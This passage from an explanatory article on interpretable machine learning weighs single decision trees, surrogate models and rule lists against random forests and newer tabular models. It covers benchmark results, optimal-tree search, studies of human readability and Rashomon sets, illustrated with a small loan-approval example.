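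Every split in an ART or a most representative tree occurs somewhere in the forest, so the forest does use that variable. A tree fitted to the forest's predictions may instead split on a variable the forest doesn't use but that is correlated with one it does. Even a variable the forest uses may be unrelated to the outcome. The most representative tree that split on all 92 useless variables represented its forest fairly, while an ART that leaves out such splits may describe the data better and the forest worse.

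Before using a surrogate to explain a decision, a lender should check that it agrees with the forest about that applicant. Where they disagree, as tree 1 and the loan forest do, the surrogate would explain a decision that the lender did not make. Even where they agree, their reasons may differ. The one-split surrogate refuses the applicant because their income is below 52.5. The forest's refusal also depends on their debt of 50, and paying off 5 of it would reverse the decision.

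The difficulty goes away if the lender uses the surrogate to make the decisions, because the surrogate's rules then explain those decisions exactly. Fidelity to the forest no longer matters, and the choice depends on how much accuracy the lender loses. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes hybrid models, which offer a compromise. A short set of rules decides the cases it covers and a complex model decides the rest, and the designer chooses what share the rules should handle.

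## Whether a readable model must be less accurate

The usual objection to making decisions with one small tree or a short list of rules is that the decisions will be worse. Breiman called this conflict the *Occam dilemma*, after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Ensembles such as forests and boosted trees predict better than single trees.
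2. The gap remains even against the best possible small tree, which a greedy algorithm may not find.
3. People can read small trees but not forests.
4. Explaining a forest afterwards does not make up for being unable to read it.

### Ensembles against single trees

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because he thought that working out how 100 trees had voted was "a Herculean task".

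The grades for prediction came from ten data sets on which Breiman compared forests with single CART trees. The last column below is calculated from the two error rates.

| Data | Single tree, error (%) | Forest, error (%) | Share of errors the forest removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 | 4% |
| Glass fragments | 30.4 | 22.0 | 28% |
| Soybean diseases | 8.6 | 5.7 | 34% |
| DNA | 6.2 | 3.9 | 37% |
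| Satellite images | 14.8 | 8.6 | 42% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 | 51% |
| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 5.5 | 51% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 | 64% |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 | 73% |
| Shuttle | 0.062 | 0.007 | 89% |

This is a fairer test than comparing a forest with its own unpruned, randomised trees, because the single trees here were grown to be used alone. The forest was more accurate every time, but the margin varied widely.

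The forest is more accurate than a single tree because averaging many trees removes variance. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the training records could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. But averaging can't cancel noise in the outcome, which is probably why the forest gained so little on diabetes. A few measurements don't determine who has diabetes, whereas a letter's shape nearly always determines which letter it is.

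The gap is larger on the household-income survey that Liu and colleagues used to test their rule extraction. The survey has 4,000 respondents and 15,000 variables. A tree with four leaves, which uses variables such as the spouse's years of education, explains 0.28 of the variance in income among new respondents. An ensemble of 500 boosted trees of depth six explains 0.55, but it amounts to 32,000 rules, which would take about 89 hours to read at ten seconds each.

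But this compares two extremes, the four-leaf tree and the full ensemble. The ten rules that Liu and colleagues extracted from the ensemble explain 0.50, which closes 0.22 of the 0.27 gap. A four-leaf tree can give only four different predictions, while ten rules whose weights add up can give as many as 1,024. Most of the loss therefore came from using a single tiny tree, and much less came from requiring a model that a person can read.

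Forests are also no longer the best predictors for tables of data. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on 51 data sets with Elo ratings, which score each method by how often it beats the others. A random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000, and a method rated 400 points above another wins about ten out of eleven comparisons with it. Here are some of the ratings from June 2025, with the win rates against the forest that they imply.

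| Method | Elo | Implied wins against the forest |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network), tuned and ensembled | 1,569 | 96% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned and ensembled | 1,532 | 96% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), default settings | 1,432 | 92% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | – |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | 919 | 39% |
| Linear model, default settings | 856 | 30% |

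Pretrained tabular models have since moved well ahead of boosted trees. These neural networks are trained on huge numbers of artificial tables. Given a new table, they read its labelled rows and predict the rest without further training. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 1,962 for its largest model on the TabArena leaderboard of 19 October 2026, just ahead of LimiX-2 at 1,952. The best tuned trees and conventional networks were more than 300 points behind the smallest Kumo model. In the ranking of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026), the largest Kumo model wins 95% of its comparisons.

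Boosted trees still do better on some kinds of data. When the test rows came from groups absent from the training data, the largest Kumo model came fourth, behind tuned LightGBM and two conventional networks. On tables with more than 100,000 training rows it came ninth.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found much closer results in *OmniTabBench*. Of 1,815 data sets, boosted trees did best on 31.6%, conventional neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN, an earlier pretrained model, on 34.5%. They ran every model with default settings and included neither a forest nor a single tree. Boosted trees tended to do best when the features were heavily skewed, which makes sense because a split depends only on the order of the values.

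Win counts and Elo ratings don't show the size of a win, so *TabArena* also reports differences in error. The best method on each data set had, on average, 8.3% lower error than tuned and ensembled LightGBM and 30.6% lower error than the tuned and ensembled linear model.

The first premise therefore holds, but a forest is now a compromise, because someone who cares only about accuracy would choose a pretrained network or tuned boosted trees. The forest's remaining advantage over the network is that people can trace its predictions to leaves and past records.

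### The best small tree

CART chooses one split at a time, so a poor CART tree doesn't prove that no good tree of that size exists. An *optimal* tree has the fewest training errors of any tree within a size limit. For a set of records D and a depth limit d, the smallest possible number of errors is

$$E(D,d) = \min\Bigl\{\text{errors of one leaf},\ \min_{s}\bigl[E(D_s^{left},\,d-1) + E(D_s^{right},\,d-1)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

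where s runs over all possible splits and E(D, 0) is the number of errors of a single leaf. The program tries every split at the root and finds the best tree for each side. It can solve the two sides separately and store the answers, because the same group of records often turns up again by another route. This search would find the narrow band from the first section that a greedy algorithm misses.

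van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, compared the two approaches on 109 data sets with two classes, between 250 and 100,000 records and at most 50 features. With the same depth limit, the optimal tree was more accurate on new records by an average of 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five.

Without a depth limit, CART was marginally more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. Optimal search therefore makes a tree smaller at a given accuracy but doesn't raise the best accuracy a single tree can reach. Breiman reports no depth limit for the trees in the table above, so replacing them with small optimal trees would probably not close much of their gap to the forest. This is an inference, since van der Linden and colleagues did not test forests.

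Their other experiments show when a small tree loses little accuracy. In one, they generated records from a hidden tree with eight leaves. With enough records, both methods predicted perfectly, but the optimal tree had eight leaves and CART's had 11. When CART was limited to a depth of three, the hidden tree's true depth, its accuracy levelled off at 98% however much data it received. When they mislabelled some of the training records, the optimal trees were more accurate than CART with or without a depth limit, and CART without a limit did worst at high levels of noise.

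Small trees did worse when the true boundary between the classes was a slanted line. A tree can only approximate such a line with a staircase of splits, so the unlimited CART trees were more accurate. Big trees also did better on large data sets. On two data sets with more than half a million records each, CART kept improving as the data grew, and some of its trees reached tens of thousands of nodes. But on electricity-market data with 10,000 training records, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more than a hundred.

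The smallest tree that fits the data can be less accurate than a slightly larger one. *Exploring the Decision Forest* describes an experiment with five yes/no features, and so 32 possible records. The researchers built every tree that classified 31 of the records correctly and tested it on the last one. The true rule was "(X and Y and Z) or (A and B)", and the smallest tree that represents it correctly has eight splits. Any smaller tree that fitted the 31 records therefore had to be wrong about the last. The smallest trees made more errors than slightly larger ones. Van der Linden and colleagues likewise found that the size of optimal trees needs to be tuned on held-back data.

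Computing time is the other limit. At depth four, their program took seconds on 10,000 records with 200 yes/no features but more than two hours on 100,000 records with 300. In *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), researchers listed all the near-optimal trees for several problems and found that the splits close to the leaves were mostly the ones a greedy algorithm would choose. To save time, their method therefore searches thoroughly near the root and greedily below. They left two exact solvers out of their tests on trees of depth six because the solvers took much longer.

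### What people can read

The survey by Piltaver and colleagues suggested that long paths slow readers more than extra leaves elsewhere in the tree. Deeper trees soon produce long explanations. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, a 2023 paper, compared CART trees of at most four levels with trees allowed up to 20. The deeper trees' explanations contained well over the five to nine conditions that earlier research suggests a person can handle. The deeper trees also scored lower on both of the paper's accuracy measures, although this was an early test without the usual pruning.

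*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023) cites research in clinical settings in which more complex rules led to slower responses and lower satisfaction. An optimal tree for its health data had 19 leaves, a depth of five and an accuracy of 90.9%. Its study with readers used trees of depth four.

How readable a model is also depends on the reader. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people recruited online tried to predict what a computer agent would do. People who saw the agent's strategy as a tree predicted more actions correctly than people who read it as text. But they found a carefully worded text more useful than the tree, and those with little experience of computing predicted better from that text.

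*EUCA* (2021) reports interviews with members of the public about explanations for tasks such as valuing a house or recognising a bird. One participant called the decision tree "the most logical one", but several thought even a tree with two features and two levels did not belong on the first screen. Others wanted the tool to highlight the branch their own input followed, a feature tree-drawing tools already offer.

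These studies show that many people can read small trees, but they don't compare small trees with forests. The closest comparison is in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where participants used a tree, a list of rules or a neural network as a decision aid. They were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as easier to use and interpret. A set of 32,000 rules is clearly too long to read, but a person doesn't have to read them all to understand one decision.

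The experiments measured speed, correct reading and preference, but not whether readable models lead to better decisions, so the evidence on decisions comes from individual cases.

Breiman once showed Colorado judges a large tree that predicted the time from arraignment to sentencing. One split separated a district with longer delays, and Breiman overheard a judge say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge could see the delay in the tree, but it would have been hard to find in a forest. However, the tree showed only that cases there took longer. The judge supplied the cause, and a readable model can make a prejudice look like a finding when people explain its splits in this way.

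The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin describes a more encouraging case, a project to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple linear model. Power engineers could read the linear model, and their comments helped Rudin's team find problems in the data and redefine the task. Rudin says this made the predictions more accurate overall. But people can also find bad records by inspecting a forest with the right tool, as the bank manager did with RuleExplorer. Neither case had a comparison group.

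### The case for starting with a readable model

In the title of a 2019 article, Rudin urged people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, goes further and argues that on most noisy tabular data there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. If that is right, the second premise fails on such data and the fourth hardly matters, because a readable model can replace the forest.

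Part of the disagreement is about which models count as simple. Rudin thinks Breiman had only linear models and CART trees in mind. Rudin's own list includes optimal trees, scorecards and *generalized additive models*, which add up a separate curve for each feature. In a linear model of reoffending, risk has to change by the same amount with every year of age, whereas in an additive model it can fall and then level off, and readers can still see the effect of age in a single plot.

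The theoretical argument relies on what Breiman called the *Rashomon effect*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Many different models often have almost the same error. Rudin's argument runs as follows:

- Random noise in the outcome makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models do worse on new records.
- An analyst who sees this restricts the search to simpler models, and within that simpler class a larger share of the models are about equally good.
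- Every complex model is surrounded by slightly different models with nearly the same predictions, and some of these are simpler. If the set of good models is large enough to contain a whole neighbourhood of this kind, it contains a simple model too.

The last step assumes that the simpler class can closely approximate the more complex one. The argument shows only that a good simple model exists, and finding it can still take a long search. It doesn't cover problems with little noise, such as recognising objects in images, where Rudin agrees that complex networks are far better.

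Breiman's table fits this account fairly well, since the forest's smallest advantage was on diabetes and its largest were on shuttle data, letters and digits. The household income data fit it less well. They are noisy, since even the best model leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, yet a four-leaf tree explains only half of what the best model does. The ten rules do much better, but their R² is still 0.05 below the best model's.

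Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair Isaac, made a version of Rudin's argument in his 2001 reply to Breiman's *Statistical Modeling*. He reported that models using 27 to 36 characteristics had performed equally well on test data, and that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception. Rudin says it is the norm and points to newer credit data with the same result.

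Breiman also replied that the "soundest path" was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". A simple model that predicts badly is easy to understand but misrepresents what it models. This is a good objection to a simple model that is much less accurate than a complex one, but it doesn't apply when the simple model is just as accurate.

Recent benchmarks further challenge Rudin's position. The 2025 essay says that complex neural networks have not "made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. But pretrained networks now lead *TabArena* by a wide margin, and its data sets include many ordinary business and scientific tables. These results show that complexity can help with tables, but they don't refute the narrower claim that it doesn't help on noisy problems. The rankings don't separate noisy data from clean data, and the linear models in them are simpler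 than the models Rudin recommends. A lender can test the claim by fitting a good additive model or scorecard, an optimal tree and the best available black box to its own records and comparing their accuracy.

The fourth premise matters where a readable model is still less accurate than the forest. It is strongest for surrogate models, because they can disagree with the forest and none was best on every measure in the 2026 comparison. It is weaker for record weights and the reasons a solver finds, because both are exact.

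Exact explanations can take a lot of computation, and combining readable models does not produce a readable whole. Bassan and colleagues proved that Shapley values are hard to compute for trees that vote, even if the features are independent and every tree is tiny. TreeSHAP is fast because it explains the average of the trees' outputs, which it can handle one tree at a time. Bassan and colleagues also found that combining just two linear models makes several kinds of explanation hard to compute.

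Even an exact explanation that is quick to compute covers only one prediction. That may be enough for a refused applicant, but a regulator who wants to know how the model treats everyone would need to examine all its rules, which is possible with a scorecard but not with 32,000 rules. The fourth premise is therefore much stronger for people who have to approve a model than for people who want to understand their own case.

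### Equally good trees with different reasons

The Rashomon effect makes readable models easier to find but also makes their explanations less certain. In Breiman's example, a regression may use only five of 30 variables, and there are about 140,000 ways to choose them. Many of the resulting regressions usually come within 1% of the lowest error, and each gives a different account of which variables matter.

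A *Rashomon set* collects all the models of one kind that are nearly as good as the best. For trees, researchers usually score a tree T by its error plus a penalty λ for each leaf, and keep every tree whose score is within a chosen fraction ε of the best score:

$$\text{score}(T) = \frac{\text{errors}(T)}{n} + \lambda \cdot \text{leaves}(T), \qquad \mathcal R = \{\,T : \text{score}(T) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\text{score}(T^*)\,\}$$

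Here T* is the best tree and n is the number of training records. The nine loans are few enough to find the whole set by hand. Let λ and ε both be 0.05, and let the thresholds be midpoints between neighbouring values in the full data. The best trees have three leaves and make no errors, so they score 0.15 and the limit is 0.1575. A tree with two leaves misclassifies at least one loan and scores at least 0.211, and a tree with four leaves scores at least 0.20. The Rashomon set is therefore every three-leaf tree that classifies all nine loans correctly.

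There are 14 such trees. Each one approves borrowers whose income is above one limit and whose debt is at most another. Each pair of limits appears twice, once with income at the root and once with debt there.

| Income must be above | Debt must be at most | Decision for the applicant (income 45, debt 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 27.5 or 32.5 | 45 | refuse |
| 27.5 or 32.5 | 52.5 | approve |
| 27.5 or 32.5 | 57.5 | approve |
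| 32.5 | 65 | approve |

Ten of the 14 trees approve the applicant and four refuse. All 14 are equally accurate on the training data, equally small and equally easy to read. A lender who picked one of the four could say, "We refused you because your debt is above 45." That would correctly describe the chosen tree, but the data support the ten trees that approve the applicant just as well.

TreePOD, a visual tool for choosing among good trees, plots size against accuracy. Sondag and colleagues explain that it guides the user to the trees on the *Pareto front*, which no other tree beats on one measure without being worse on the other. For the loans, the front has a single leaf that gets five of nine right, a tree with one split that gets eight, and trees with two splits that get all nine. The plot is good for showing how much accuracy each extra split adds. But all 14 perfect trees fall on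 the same point, so it would not show that they disagree about the applicant.

TimberTrek was built to show the trees at such a point. It combines the rules of more than a thousand near-optimal trees into one hierarchy, drawn as a set of rings, and the user can open any tree as an ordinary diagram. For the loans, the innermost ring would be half income and half debt. A credit expert could then rule out trees that make no sense, such as one that allows a debt of 65 on an income of 33. Rudin sees this freedom as an advantage of having many good models. The same freedom lets a lender choose the tree whose reasons are most convenient, and outsiders would not know that the lender had other trees to choose from.

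Rudin's group has proposed the *Rashomon importance distribution*, a way to assess which variables matter without relying on one model. It finds the good models for many bootstrap samples of the data and reports the range of each variable's importance across them. In the loan example, every tree in the set uses both income and debt, so concluding that both matter is safer than trusting any particular threshold.

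Breiman's remedy was to average the competing models. Averaging the 14 loan trees would give the applicant 10/14, or 0.71, in favour of approval. But the result is another ensemble and, like a forest, it is hard to read. A lender that wants to keep a single tree can instead check how many of the equally good trees agree with it about each applicant, and have a person review the cases where the trees are divided.
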